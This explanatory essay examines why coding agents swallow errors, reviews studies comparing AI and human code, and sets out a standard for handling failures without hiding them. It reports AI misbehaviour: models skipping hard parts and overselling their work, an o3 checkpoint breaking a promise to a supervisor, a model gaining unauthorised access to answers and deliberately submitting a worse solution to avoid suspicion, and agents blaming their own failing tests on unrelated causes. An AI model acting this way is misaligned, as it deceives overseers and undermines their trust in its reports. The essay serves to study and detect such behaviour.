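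In *AIRA*, William Parris applies this kind of reasoning to ordinary code with his Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. He suggests that people and simple automated tests penalise a crash much more than a degraded or wrong result, so over many rounds of training, models learn to write code that appears to work under the conditions a grader is likely to check. This would explain all the patterns his framework looks for.

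Greenblatt's explanation is broader. He uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for an AI's tendency to try to look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. He traces the learned habits behind it mainly to how developers grade work that is hard to check. When he gave Claude Opus 4.5 large projects, it tended to skip difficult parts whose absence was not obvious, then present a long list of what it had done. He guesses that training had rewarded the model for skipping parts where a failure would show and not mentioning that it had skipped them.

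Other explanations for error suppression don't involve rewards for hiding errors, and each makes different predictions. Models learn from human code, which contains many bad error handlers. They may not know which errors matter in an unfamiliar project, or they may be following an instruction to write "robust" code.

| Main cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Rewards for code that appears to work | Models swallow more errors after training on feedback than before it |
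| Apparent-success-seeking | Models that swallow errors also oversell their work elsewhere, especially where checking is hard |
| Imitation of human code | Models swallow errors about as often as human programmers do, even before any training on feedback |
| Ignorance of which errors matter | Models overreact to some errors as well as ignoring others, and improve when they know what the code is for |
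| Instructions to be robust | Handlers become rarer when the instruction is removed |

In Parris's comparison, files attributed to AI had 1.8 times as many serious findings as human code, which is evidence against simple imitation. It doesn't rule imitation out, because the files were not matched by type of program, and some types, such as code that calls many outside services, tend to need more handlers. The comparison also doesn't help choose among the other four explanations, since AI code could contain more swallowed errors than human code under any of them.

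Differences between models provide some further evidence. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) examined 450 generated programs and found that some models included basic error handling far more often than others. If all of them had absorbed the same habits from public code, they should have differed less. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) found that the models it tested seldom used `try` blocks, so not every language model over-catches. But neither result shows whether the handlers that did appear swallowed errors. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* treats the presence of error handling as a sign of quality, and a grader that did the same would reward a handler simply for being there.

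The HBase programmer who wrote "Will never happen" in an empty handler suppressed an error out of ignorance, and agents presumably do this too. If ignorance is the cause, agents should also sometimes stop a program over a trivial error, as the HDFS datanodes did. A fair test would have to count both the serious errors that agents ignore and the trivial ones that they treat as fatal.

### An experiment on what models think the grader wants

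The best evidence for separating these explanations comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI. The paper tests whether a model's coding style depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. One of the three style choices it tests is whether to catch exceptions and return a fallback or write code that stops at the first violated condition. The other two are which of two ways to build lists and whether to use single or double quotation marks.

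In one experiment, two copies of a model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred fallbacks and users preferred code that stops on an error, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model mainly aimed to satisfy users, both copies should write the code that their documents said users preferred. If it mainly aimed to score well, both should write the code that the grader preferred. If its style was a fixed habit, whether from human code or past rewards, both copies should write the same kind of code.

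Højmark and colleagues repeated this with four versions of a model saved at different points in the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over the three style choices and 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences as training went on. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and the company's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to every authority. The shift towards the grader's preferences was clearest on short Python problems and uncertain on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

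The effect extended beyond coding style. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents stated that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they stated that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This supports Greenblatt's idea that a general tendency affects both code and honesty.

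Imitation and ignorance would not explain why the models became more sensitive to the grader during training. Instructions could explain some of the behaviour, since a model may add handlers to please anyone it favours. The researchers trained one model to favour OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents claiming that the leadership liked `try` blocks. When asked for a function to replace the word "bad" with "good" in a list of sentences, the model planned a separate handler for each stage and a fallback for anything else. A user who asks for "robust" code might get a milder version of this behaviour.

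The experiment shows that models will write more fallbacks if they come to believe the grader wants them, but not that they already believe this, so it doesn't explain why they over-catch in normal use. The published results for o3 also combine the three style choices, so they don't show how much the error-handling choice changed on its own. Højmark and colleagues reported that choice separately for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack its tests. On short Python problems, the trained model responded more strongly than the original to the grader's supposed preference about error handling, as it did for the other two choices.

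### The comparison that is still missing

Parris suggests that future work run a more direct test by giving the same tasks to a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and to a version of that model trained on human feedback. If the second model suppresses more errors, the later training is responsible. No published study appears to have made this comparison for error handling.

The closest study is *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026), which compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions. In one comparison of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, redundant code or text accounted for 10% of the base version's failures and 58% of the instruction-trained version's. This shows that later training can change how a model fails and can encourage unnecessary additions. But much of the extra material was explanation around otherwise plausible code, not handlers that concealed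 errors.

A good experiment would need more than two versions of the model, because learning to follow instructions, learning from human ratings and learning from test results could affect error handling differently. The researchers would also need to cause errors in the finished programs and count how many the programs suppressed, since counting `try` blocks doesn't distinguish handlers that deal with errors properly from those that hide them. To test the reward explanation directly, they could train two copies of the same model, one with a heavy penalty for crashes and the other with an equal penalty for wrong values, and compare the results.

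### Habit and concealment

An agent can suppress an error out of habit, adding `except Exception: return 0` because similar code has usually led to good results. This differs from knowingly concealing a failure, where the agent has information that something went wrong and acts to keep its overseer from finding out. The handler might be identical in both cases, and people disagree about whether to call the habit deceptive too.

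One argument for calling error suppression deceptive is that deception doesn't always require intent. Some orchids attract male wasps by resembling females, and biologists call this deception even though orchids have no intentions. The resemblance persists because it fools wasps. Likewise, if suppressing errors became common in models because it fooled graders, the habit exists partly because it misleads people. This argument depends on the reward explanation being correct, however. If models copied the habit from human programmers, they didn't acquire it because it fooled graders.

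The agent may also have the relevant knowledge without using it. When Greenblatt asked Claude whether it had completed all of his instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. He thinks it is good that the model didn't lie, but he also sees the admission as a sign that it may have known at some level that the work was incomplete. An agent might similarly be able to list the failures its error handlers would hide, if somebody asked.

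On the other hand, anyone who reads the code can see that the handler returns 0, and it often logs a message when it does. Human programmers write the same thing when tired or in a hurry, and their colleagues call it careless. Greenblatt himself had not seen the Claude models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. Calling every bad handler deceptive would also make it harder to single out the much more serious cases.

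Højmark and colleagues cite one such case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It seems best to reserve "deceptive" for cases like this, with evidence of knowing concealment, and to call the error handler written out of habit "misleading".

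An agent that suppresses errors out of habit should write the same handlers whether or not it expects an inspection, so an inspection will find them. An agent that is concealing something may behave better when it expects one. Changing what an agent believes about inspections could therefore help to tell the two apart. A model that switches to single quotation marks to please a grader isn't hiding anything, though, so a change in behaviour wouldn't prove concealment by itself.

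One of the small models in the experiment by Hu and colleagues could still identify the tricks as reward hacks when the researchers asked about them. But when it used the same tricks itself, its reasoning described them as a way of preventing reward hacking. The text doesn't show whether this was a lie or a rationalisation.

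## How much error suppression is found in agent-written code

In the closest comparison so far, a scanner flagged exception handling in about 28% of agent-written files and 19% of similar human-written files. Some studies of single functions written by older models found the opposite, largely because they counted different things. None of these studies measured error suppression directly by making the programs fail and counting the errors that disappeared.

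### A matched comparison of files

The comparison comes from *AIRA*, the framework that William Parris built around his hypothesis about training rewards. Its scanner applies 13 automatic checks to Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. One check flags handlers that swallow or neutralise exceptions. Others flag, for example, switches that disable safeguards or retries that could repeat a write.

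Parris ran the scanner on 955 files from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by coding agents. He compared these with 955 files of similar language and size from pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. In an earlier pilot, he used 300 files on each side and took the human files from projects that had not changed since before 2022.

| | Pilot: AI | Pilot: human | Ratio | Matched: AI | Matched: human | Ratio |
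|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity findings per file | 0.267 | 0.203 | 1.3 | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |
| JavaScript only | 0.54 | 0.17 | 3.18 | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| Python only | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| TypeScript only | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| Failures on the exception check | 61 | 43 | 1.42 | 263 | 185 | 1.42 |

The 1.42 on the exception check reflects error suppression more directly than the headline 1.80 for high-severity findings. The high-severity total includes many problems that have little to do with suppressed errors, and a single bad file can inflate it. In the pilot, one human-written TypeScript file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in its group. Without that file, the human rate falls from 0.32 to 0.10, which is below the agents' 0.15.

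The exception check, by contrast, appears to count each failing file only once. If so, 27.5% of the agents' files failed, compared with 19.4% of the human files. If the files are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates is roughly 1.2 to 1.7. The true uncertainty is larger because files in the same project tend to be written in similar ways, and the agents' files came from only 135 projects, about seven from each. The human files came from 279 projects.

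The pilot gave the same ratio of 1.42, although its sample was so small that the result is also barely compatible with no difference. The severity results were much less stable. In Python, agents and people had similar rates of high-severity findings per file in the pilot, but in the larger comparison the agents' rate was more than twice as high. The human rate hardly changed between the two, while the agents' rate nearly tripled, even though both sets of agent files came from AIDev. The Python result evidently depends heavily on which files are sampled.

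If the ratio of 1.42 is about right, the scanner would flag about 55 files in a 200-file project written by agents and 39 in a similar project written by people. Most of what an overseer found in the agents' project would therefore have equivalents in the human one.

### Reasons to doubt the ratio

Parris proposed the hypothesis, designed the checks to fit it, built the scanner and ran the comparison. The scanner is open source and gives the same result every time, so other researchers can repeat his work, but *AIRA* doesn't estimate how many of the flagged handlers an independent programmer would consider wrong. The severity ratings are rules of thumb. When Parris scanned six company systems, 11 of the 13 checks each gave all their findings the same severity. A "high" rating therefore mostly reflects which check produced it, not how much damage the code could do.

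He also didn't match the files by purpose, so agents may fail the exception check more often simply because they write more of the code that needs handlers. People may have written some of the flagged handlers, since an agent's pull request can change a few lines of a human-written file. Undisclosed AI code among the human files would instead push the ratio towards 1.

Agents and people did about equally well on scattered fallbacks (33 failures against 35) and on return values that don't distinguish "nothing there" from "something went wrong" (30 against 32), which is the problem with the shop's price of 0. People did worse on unsupervised background tasks, with 96 failures to the agents' 80. Parris reasonably takes this as a sign that the scanner isn't simply harsher on AI code. But his hypothesis also predicts more hidden fallbacks and optimistic return values in agents' code, and the matched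 files don't show either increase.

### What agents add to real projects

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) that bore the mark of one of five AI coding assistants. They ran static checkers on each file before and after the commit and counted only new problems on lines the commit had changed, to avoid blaming agents for older code.

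Broad exception handling was the most common problem, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of all problems and 14.9% of those in Python. In one case, Claude Code changed how the program ArchiveBox loads saved data and wrapped the step in `except: pass`. If a data file was damaged, the program would skip it without any warning. The project fixed the handler within hours.

These figures only approximate suppression. The count depends on how much a handler catches, so a broad handler that shows the user a clear message can count as a problem too. Liu and colleagues had no human baseline, so the figures don't show that agents are worse than people. The researchers explain that purely human commits are hard to identify because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. Agents removed slightly more "code smells", the category that includes broad handlers, than they introduced, but the published totals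 don't show whether this holds for broad handlers in particular.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, testing them up to November 2025, and reports that the agents "repeatedly choose to suppress errors". In a journal app, the request for an AI summary failed because an agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, but the user saw a stock sentence about having had a good day. In another example, the error went only to the browser's developer console while the page kept displaying "Generating…". The group gives no rates, but people who build software by describing it to an agent could miss such failures because they may never look at the console or the code.

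### Comparisons that favour the models

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, report results that seem to contradict Parris's. They took functions from open-source projects, had three models write each one again from its description, and ran general-purpose static checkers on all the versions. An exception-handling mistake was among the five most common defects in the human Python code, but not in any model's. In Java, handlers that catch every kind of exception were the fifth most common defect in the human code, with about 10,000 cases, but were not in the top five for any model.

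The Python defect is less serious than it sounds, because the caller still gets an exception. The checker reports it as `raise-missing-from` when a handler catches one exception and raises another without `from err`, which links the two in the better version of `get_price`. Without that link, the cause is harder to trace. A handler that returns 0 can't trigger this warning, because it raises nothing. The warning made up only 2.4% of the defects in the human Python code.

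A security scan of the same Python functions found 13,157 places in the human code with a missing or faulty check for exceptional conditions, and 1,539 in ChatGPT's. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took this to confirm that human projects often lack exception handling. An unchecked error code can also hide a failure, so the result is evidence that people are not always more careful.

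However, the models' functions were only about half as long as the human ones, which gave them less room for mistakes. The other two models in the study, Qwen and DeepSeek, had 8,214 and 528 such places. Per line of code, Qwen's rate was about 10% above the human rate, and DeepSeek's was less than a tenth of it. The models differed so much that a single figure for "AI code" would mean little.

Improta and colleagues suggest that the models' functions are short partly because they leave out error handling and unusual cases. A function with no handler can't swallow an exception, so Parris's exception check would have nothing to flag. If the database connection dropped, a `get_price` with no `try` block would raise an exception that would reach the checkout. Some researchers would still rate that version as worse than one with a handler, because they count missing error handling as a lack of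 robustness. In *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation*, an average of 43.1% of the models' code was less robust than the human version, and missing error handling was one of the reasons.

A model can also make both kinds of mistake. *From Misuse to Mastery* (2023) found incomplete exception handling in ChatGPT's solutions to 81 of 92 programming tasks, but also listed the abuse of `try` blocks as one of the model's main problems. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that in Java, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B often raised a generic exception where a specific one would have been more useful. This doesn't hide the error, but it encourages over-catching, because a caller can hardly catch a generic exception without catching everything else.

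The setting probably matters as much as the method of counting. The models in the function studies, where the ChatGPT version was GPT-3.5, wrote one function at a time, outside any project, and couldn't run it. Agents work on whole projects, where they deal with files and networks and see what happens when code crashes. The choice of checker seems less important. Improta's group and Liu's both used Pylint for Python, but broad handlers were the most common problem in the agents' commits and weren't among the top five for any model that wrote isolated functions.

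Newer models may not write such short functions. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks on which the earlier models had tended to do badly. Its functions were almost as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and somewhat shorter in C. The checkers found 933 defects in its code and 947 in the human code. The researchers didn't report exception handlers separately, so the extra length could reflect careful error handling, swallowed errors or neither.

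### Handlers that no test has run

A bad handler can stay in a project for a long time if no test runs it. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 pull requests, also from AIDev, by five coding agents. They could measure test coverage for 1,877 accepted pull requests. For each, they ran all the project's tests, including any the agent had written, and recorded which of the agent's new lines ran. The miss rate is the share of those new lines that did not run.

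| Kind of new line | Java: lines | Java: miss rate | Python: lines | Python: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try-catch | 43 | 86.0% | 1,356 | 81.0% |
| Raising an exception | 80 | 67.5% | 536 | 82.3% |
| Return | 367 | 39.8% | 2,189 | 71.4% |
| Method call | 403 | 36.7% | 4,516 | 73.6% |
| Assignment | 671 | 16.1% | 9,472 | 63.1% |
| All kinds together | 2,068 | 28% | 29,368 | 65% |

The last row is a weighted average of the study's figures for every kind of line. In Java, tests missed try-catch lines about three times as often as new lines in general. The Java figure rests on only 43 try-catch lines, of which tests missed 37, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. The Python sample is much larger, but the gap is smaller because tests missed most of the other lines too. They missed 58.4% of the new import lines, which normally run as soon as a test loads the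 file. Much of the Python miss rate therefore seems to come from files that no test loaded, where every line is missed whatever it contains.

A miss rate measures how well the tests exercise the code, not whether a handler is good or bad. If no test makes the database fail, the tests will miss both the handler that raises `PriceUnavailable` and the one that returns 0. Even a test that runs a handler may accept a wrong default, as with the price lookup. The researchers also classified each line by the innermost construct around it, so the line `return 0` inside a handler would presumably count as a return rather than as part of the handler.

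Agents wrote all the pull requests in the study, so its coverage figures can't show that agents are more negligent than people. Tests of human code probably also miss handlers more often than other lines, because handlers run only when something goes wrong. Yuan and colleagues found untested handlers in human-written software behind some of the outages they studied. The coverage figures still give an overseer good reason not to treat passing tests as evidence that an agent's handlers work.

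Agents often don't add the missing tests themselves. Of the pull requests that changed a program's code, 50.4% included no change to its tests. Even when agents added or edited tests in Python projects, this increased coverage of their new lines in only 22.5% of cases.

More recent agents also tend to miss errors that their own tests don't expose. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents including Claude Opus 5.5 worked on software in successive stages, and hidden tests checked each stage. In 94.9% of cases where a stage had an error, the agent never noticed it afterwards. Agents noticed the error in 50 cases and made a repair in 34 of them. When an agent's own tests were still failing at the end of a stage, it usually described the failure as unrelated to its work or predating it (321 of 367 stages). Some of these explanations may have been correct, but an overseer would have to investigate the failing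 test to find out.

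## Deciding which errors may be contained and which must be reported

A scanner can flag a handler that returns a default value, but it can't determine whether the default is acceptable. Defaulting to a price of 0 loses a shop money, but leaving a blank space in place of a product photo does it almost no harm. In *AIRA*, Parris concedes that some of the patterns his scanner flags are intentional. So before looking for suppressed errors, an overseer needs a standard for what the program should do when each operation fails.

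### Four questions and four outcomes

For each operation that can fail, whoever writes the standard should ask:

1. Does the program need the result, or can it do its job without it?
2. Could a person or another piece of code mistake a substitute for the real value?
3. Who can repair the problem? It might be the same code trying again, the code that called it, a user or an engineer.
4. How soon must they know?

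The answers lead to one of four outcomes, or to several in turn.

| Outcome | When it fits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retry within a limit | The problem may go away by itself, and repeating the operation does no harm | A maximum number of attempts, and a plan for when the last one fails |
| Use a labelled fallback | The work can continue with something less than the real result | A label that whoever receives the fallback will act on |
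| Pass the error on | The program needs the result, no substitute will do, and someone else may have other options | The original error, attached to the new one |
| Stop | Continuing could do damage | A limit on how much stops, and a way to restart |

The fourth question determines how to deliver the report. A customer at the checkout needs to know within seconds that a price is unavailable. An engineer can read about three missing photos the next morning, but should hear within minutes if every photo has disappeared.

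The code where an error occurs may be badly placed to deal with it. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Fail Fast, Fail Often* gives the example of a function that copies a file to another machine. Its programmer might make it retry for an hour before giving up, even though the application that called it may have other file servers it could switch to immediately. Retries at several levels also multiply. If three layers of a program each make three attempts, the lowest operation runs up to 27 times before the program reports an error.

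### The case for stopping early

Some engineers argue that a program should stop when it meets an error it can't repair, because continuing may cause worse trouble later. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) describes how Tandem Computers built systems that ran for years between failures. Gray wanted every module to be "fail-fast", meaning that it either works correctly or detects the fault, signals failure and stops.

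Gray's design also needs a backup process that takes over almost at once. He calculates a system's availability as

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

where both times are averages. By his figures, a conventional system that failed every two weeks and took 90 minutes to recover was available 99.6% of the time. By the same formula, a module that stopped every day would be available about 99.999% of the time if a backup replaced it within a second. Without the backup, fail-fast modules would just be unreliable.

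Gray also gives some evidence for retrying. He examined error logs from the spooler, which manages print jobs, on several dozen systems. When one process detected a fault, it stopped, and its partner tried the operation again. The partner also failed in only one of 132 cases. Gray attributes this to testing and months of use, which had removed most of the faults that recur every time and left those that depend on rare timing or a passing hardware problem. Code that an agent has just written hasn't been through that testing and use, so it may still contain faults that retrying can't fix, such as a misspelled table name in a query.

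In *Fail Fast*, the programmer James Shore similarly argues that ordinary software that automatically works around errors fails in mysterious ways later, and that failing immediately and visibly leads to fewer defects. In a follow-up, *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, he adapts the advice to whoever has to fix the problem. If only developers edit a settings file, the program can stop at the first mistake. If users edit it, he would still have the program fail fast, but might provide a tool that checks the file and lists all the problems at once.

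"Let it crash" is a slogan from Erlang, a programming language designed for fault-tolerant systems. Armstrong (2003), one of Erlang's creators, defines an error as a situation in which the programmer doesn't know what to do. Suppose a program is specified to translate "load" as 1 and "store" as 2, and it encounters "jump". Any number the programmer chose would be a guess, so the program should crash. By the same reasoning, `get_price` should not return 0 after a lost connection, because nobody specified that an unknown price is zero.

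A crash in Erlang normally ends only one small process. A separate supervisor process receives the reason for the failure and can restart the crashed process or try a simpler task. Armstrong accepts that a whole system may sometimes fail, but insists that it should never lose the reason it failed.

This approach depends on failures being clear. Helland writes in *Fail Fast Is Failing… Fast!* that cloud computing is making it harder to keep a system running by removing components that fail. A component that is slow, or that works for only some requests, may never produce the signal that would get it removed.

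### The case for carrying on

Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, deliberately made C programs ignore memory errors. A faulty C program can write past the end of the memory reserved for its data, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. Their compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, added checks that discarded these invalid writes. When a program tried to read from an invalid location, the added code supplied an invented value, cycling through small whole numbers and using 0 and 1 most often.

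A study of "failure-oblivious" computing tested five widely used programs with known memory errors: the mail readers Pine and Mutt, the web server Apache, the mail server Sendmail and the file manager Midnight Commander. It compared three versions of each program: an ordinary version, one that stopped at the first memory error, and a failure-oblivious version that kept running.

Stopping often made the programs useless. A single message with an unusual sender field prevented Pine from starting, and restarting didn't help because the message was still in the mailbox. Sendmail made a memory error every time it woke up to check for work, so the version that stopped couldn't run at all. The failure-oblivious versions kept working. The researchers ran their project's website on the failure-oblivious version of Apache for nine months. When they attacked the server repeatedly, it handled about 5.7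 times as many legitimate requests as the version that stopped. Some operations in Pine took up to eight times as long, but the delays were too short for a user to notice.

Failure-oblivious computing succeeded here under conditions that not every program meets. In Pine and Apache, the discarded data made no difference to the result. In the other three programs, an existing check rejected the damaged data and existing code handled the error. Mutt, for example, asked the mail server for a folder with a truncated name, the server replied that no such folder existed, and Mutt handled this as an ordinary error. The shop's checkout has no check that would reject a wrong price, since it accepts any number.

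Rinard and colleagues expected their method to work best where an error in one request hardly affects the next. They thought it less suitable for calculations in which one wrong value can spread through the results, and for software still in development, where someone is available to fix the fault. The price lookup is a poor candidate because a wrong price goes into the customer's bill and then the shop's accounts. Much of the code that agents write is also a poor candidate because it is still in development. The researchers warned that developers might become less careful if they relied on the method. Their compiler could log the errors, but they acknowledged that hiding errors was one of their main goals.

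The experiments covered only five programs, and the researchers tested long-term stability mostly through their own use of the programs. They also compared continuing after an error to two bad alternatives: corrupted memory and a program that would not run. A programmer who can pass an error to the calling code has a better alternative than either of these.

Many large services use a milder approach called graceful degradation, in which a less important function gets worse so that the main one can continue. Cloudflare (2025), which carries and protects traffic for many websites, describes an example from its outage on 18 November 2025. Its email security service lost access to a source of data on the reputation of IP addresses. The service kept processing and delivering mail but detected spam less accurately, and the company saw no critical effect on customers.

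### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

In a report that its customer Ventrata republished in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google blames its June outage on a lack of error handling in Service Control. This program checks requests to Google's services against quotas and other policies. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check. Engineers released it region by region, but the faulty code never ran during the rollout because no existing policy triggered it. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system and was copied to every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing value, and Service Control crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

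The crash produced a clear signal. Engineers identified the root cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. But restarting only helps if the fault is unlikely to recur, and here every copy of the program was running the same code on the same data. One bad policy also stopped all of Service Control, although the program could have rejected that policy and continued with the others.

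In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control then restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all depended on. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google admitted that Service Control lacked "randomized exponential backoff", which makes a program wait longer after each failed attempt and varies the wait at random, so that thousands of copies don't all try again at the same moment.

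Google plans to make such checks "fail open", so that a request can go through even if the check breaks. This seems reasonable for quotas, since the result might just be that a few customers exceed their limits for an hour. It would be dangerous for authorisation, which the same part of Google's infrastructure handles, because it could let strangers into customers' systems. Cloudflare's login service, Access, failed closed in the November outage. Users whose authentication failed saw an error page, and none reached the application.

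### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

The Cloudflare outage is an especially useful example because two versions of the same program read the same bad file. Cloudflare gives each web request a score that indicates whether it comes from a bot, and customers can use the scores to block bots. The scoring model reads a list of traits, called features, from a file that Cloudflare updates every few minutes. A change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. The file usually listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200.

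The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that passes requests to websites, didn't handle the resulting error, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version produced no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots turned away large numbers of genuine visitors, while those who didn't use them noticed nothing. Like the shop's price of 0, the score looked valid and could trigger a harmful decision in other code.

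The older proxy, which failed silently, did less damage overall this time. Engineers moved two important services, including Access, onto it to reduce the impact. But the error pages helped an automated test detect the problem three minutes after the first customer errors. If every customer had been using the older proxy, more websites would have stayed up, but finding out why visitors were being wrongly blocked would probably have taken longer.

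But a visible error doesn't guarantee a quick diagnosis. The crash message showed only that the program had called `unwrap` on an error value. In Rust, the language of the newer proxy, `unwrap` returns the result of an operation if it succeeded and otherwise crashes the program. A message such as "feature file exceeds the limit of 200" would have been more helpful. For a while, the system also alternated between good and bad files, so it kept recovering and failing again. Engineers first suspected an attack and took about two hours to become confident that the file was the trigger. Meanwhile, Cloudflare's debugging tools used so much computing power adding details to uncaught errors that they slowed the network further. A standard should therefore limit the volume of error reports, for example by counting identical errors instead of describing each one in full.

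Both proxies could have rejected the oversized file, kept using the previous one and alerted an engineer. This would have been a labelled fallback, as long as the alert stated how old the file was. Engineers eventually did much the same by hand, replacing the bad file with an earlier version.

### Containing an error without concealing it

Containing an error means keeping its effects from spreading. Concealing it means suppressing its signal. A programmer can do either without the other.

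| | Someone who can act finds out | Nobody who can act finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The effects stay contained | An Erlang supervisor restarts a failed process and records the reason | Apache discards an irrelevant write and keeps no log |
| The effects spread | Google's Service Control crashes in every region | `get_price` returns 0, and the shop gives goods away |

Returning 0 prevents a crash, but it doesn't contain the error, which spreads into the bill.

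Much of the dispute between the two schools disappears once containing an error and reporting it are treated as separate choices. Gray and Armstrong both try to contain errors. In Armstrong's lecture slides, an error in one process doesn't affect the others, but they can detect the failure and the reason for it. Supporters of graceful degradation can also report every fallback they use. The two schools still disagree about programs whose own data may be damaged. Armstrong would end the affected process, while Rinard would keep it running. The better choice depends on how far a wrong value could spread and whether a restart would clear the problem.

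Parris's idea of "failure truthfulness" helps to identify concealment. A system has this property if its "observable outputs accurately represent its internal success or failure state". In his example, when a function fails to save some data, the handler logs a warning and returns the status "ok". *AIRA* classes this as a concealed failure despite the log entry, because the calling code receives the same "ok" as after a successful save.

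To apply the test, an overseer can compare what the recipient gets when the operation works and when it fails. Cloudflare's newer proxy passes because visitors can easily tell an error page from a website, but the older one doesn't because it returned a zero, which looks like any other score. The recipient doesn't need every detail, so a customer can see "price unavailable" while an engineer gets the database's error message.

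A response can pass the test without being sensible. The HDFS datanodes that all shut down over a brief glitch correctly indicated that they had stopped. The test rules out untruthful responses, and the overseer still needs the four questions to choose among the rest.

### A standard for the shop

Here is how the procedure might work for four of the shop's operations.

| Operation | Allowed if it fails | Forbidden | Who must know, and when |
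|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a price at checkout | Retry twice, then use a saved price less than an hour old and marked with its age, or else pass the error on | 0, or an old price with no mark | The checkout at once, and engineers within minutes if failures are frequent |
| Load a product photo | Leave it out | A photo of another product | Engineers, in a daily count, or within minutes if most photos are missing |
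| Charge a card | Retry only if the payment service can recognise a repeated request, or else pass the error on | "Payment complete" without confirmation | The customer at once |
| Read the database address at start-up | Stop | Connecting to a test database | Whoever started the program, at once |

The shop can skip a photo because the sale doesn't depend on it and nobody will mistake a blank space for the product. Retrying a card charge is riskier, since the first attempt may have succeeded even though the confirmation never arrived. Gray explains that Tandem's systems handled this kind of problem by undoing an incomplete operation's changes before repeating it. A shop can't always undo a charge that cleanly, so it needs some way to prevent a second one.

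The price lookup might then look like this:

```python
def get_price(db, cache, item_id):
    for pause in (0, 0.1, 0.4):  # seconds
        time.sleep(pause * random.random())
        try:
            amount = db.query_value("SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
            return Price(amount, age=timedelta(0))
        except ConnectionLost as err:
            last_error = err

    count_failure("price lookup", last_error)
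    saved = cache.get(item_id)
    if saved is not None and saved.age < timedelta(hours=1):
        return saved
    raise PriceUnavailable(item_id) from last_error
```

The handler catches only lost-connection errors. If the query contains a misspelled table name, the database's exception goes straight to the checkout, with no retries or saved price to hide it. The function `count_failure` keeps a running total of failures and alerts an engineer if it rises too fast.

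The code also depends on `query_value` raising an exception if the item isn't in the table. Armstrong recommends separate functions for fetching something that should exist and searching for something that may not exist. An item in a customer's basket should have a price, so a missing price is an error. In the shop's search box, finding nothing is a normal result.

The owner has to choose the one-hour limit, because it depends on how often prices change and whether the shop is willing to honour an old price. Neither a programmer nor an agent can work this out from the code. The checkout must also use the age, for example by showing the customer when the price was last confirmed. If it reads only the amount, the old price looks current again.

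## Finding suppressed errors by reading the code

An overseer who has a standard for error handling can use a static check to look for violations. The check takes seconds even on a large program and covers handlers that no test has run. Existing tools are good at finding handlers that do nothing or catch too much, but much worse at finding a false default such as the price of 0.

### From patterns to paths

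The crudest static check is a text search, for example for the word `except`. This also matches comments and quoted text, so most tools first turn the program into a syntax tree, which shows which statements contain which others. In the first version of `get_price`, the `try` statement contains a query and a handler, and the handler contains a log call and `return 0`. A rule describes a shape to look for in the tree. This short Python program prints the line number wherever a handler directly returns a constant:

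```python
import ast, sys

tree = ast.parse(open(sys.argv[1]).read())
for node in ast.walk(tree):
    if isinstance(node, ast.ExceptHandler):
        for step in node.body:
            if isinstance(step, ast.Return) and isinstance(step.value, ast.Constant):
                print(step.lineno, "handler returns a constant")
```

The rule finds the `return 0` in `get_price`. It misses `return -1`, because Python's syntax tree represents -1 as a minus sign applied to 1, and `return []`, because a list is a different kind of node from a constant. It also misses a `return` inside an `if` within the handler. Whoever writes a rule has to think of such variants and add them.

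A rule like this examines one place in the code at a time. To find an error that gets lost as it passes between functions, a tool has to trace the error's possible routes through a call graph, a map of which functions call which. Such tools are harder to build, and the map has gaps wherever a program chooses at run time which function to call.

### How Aspirator works

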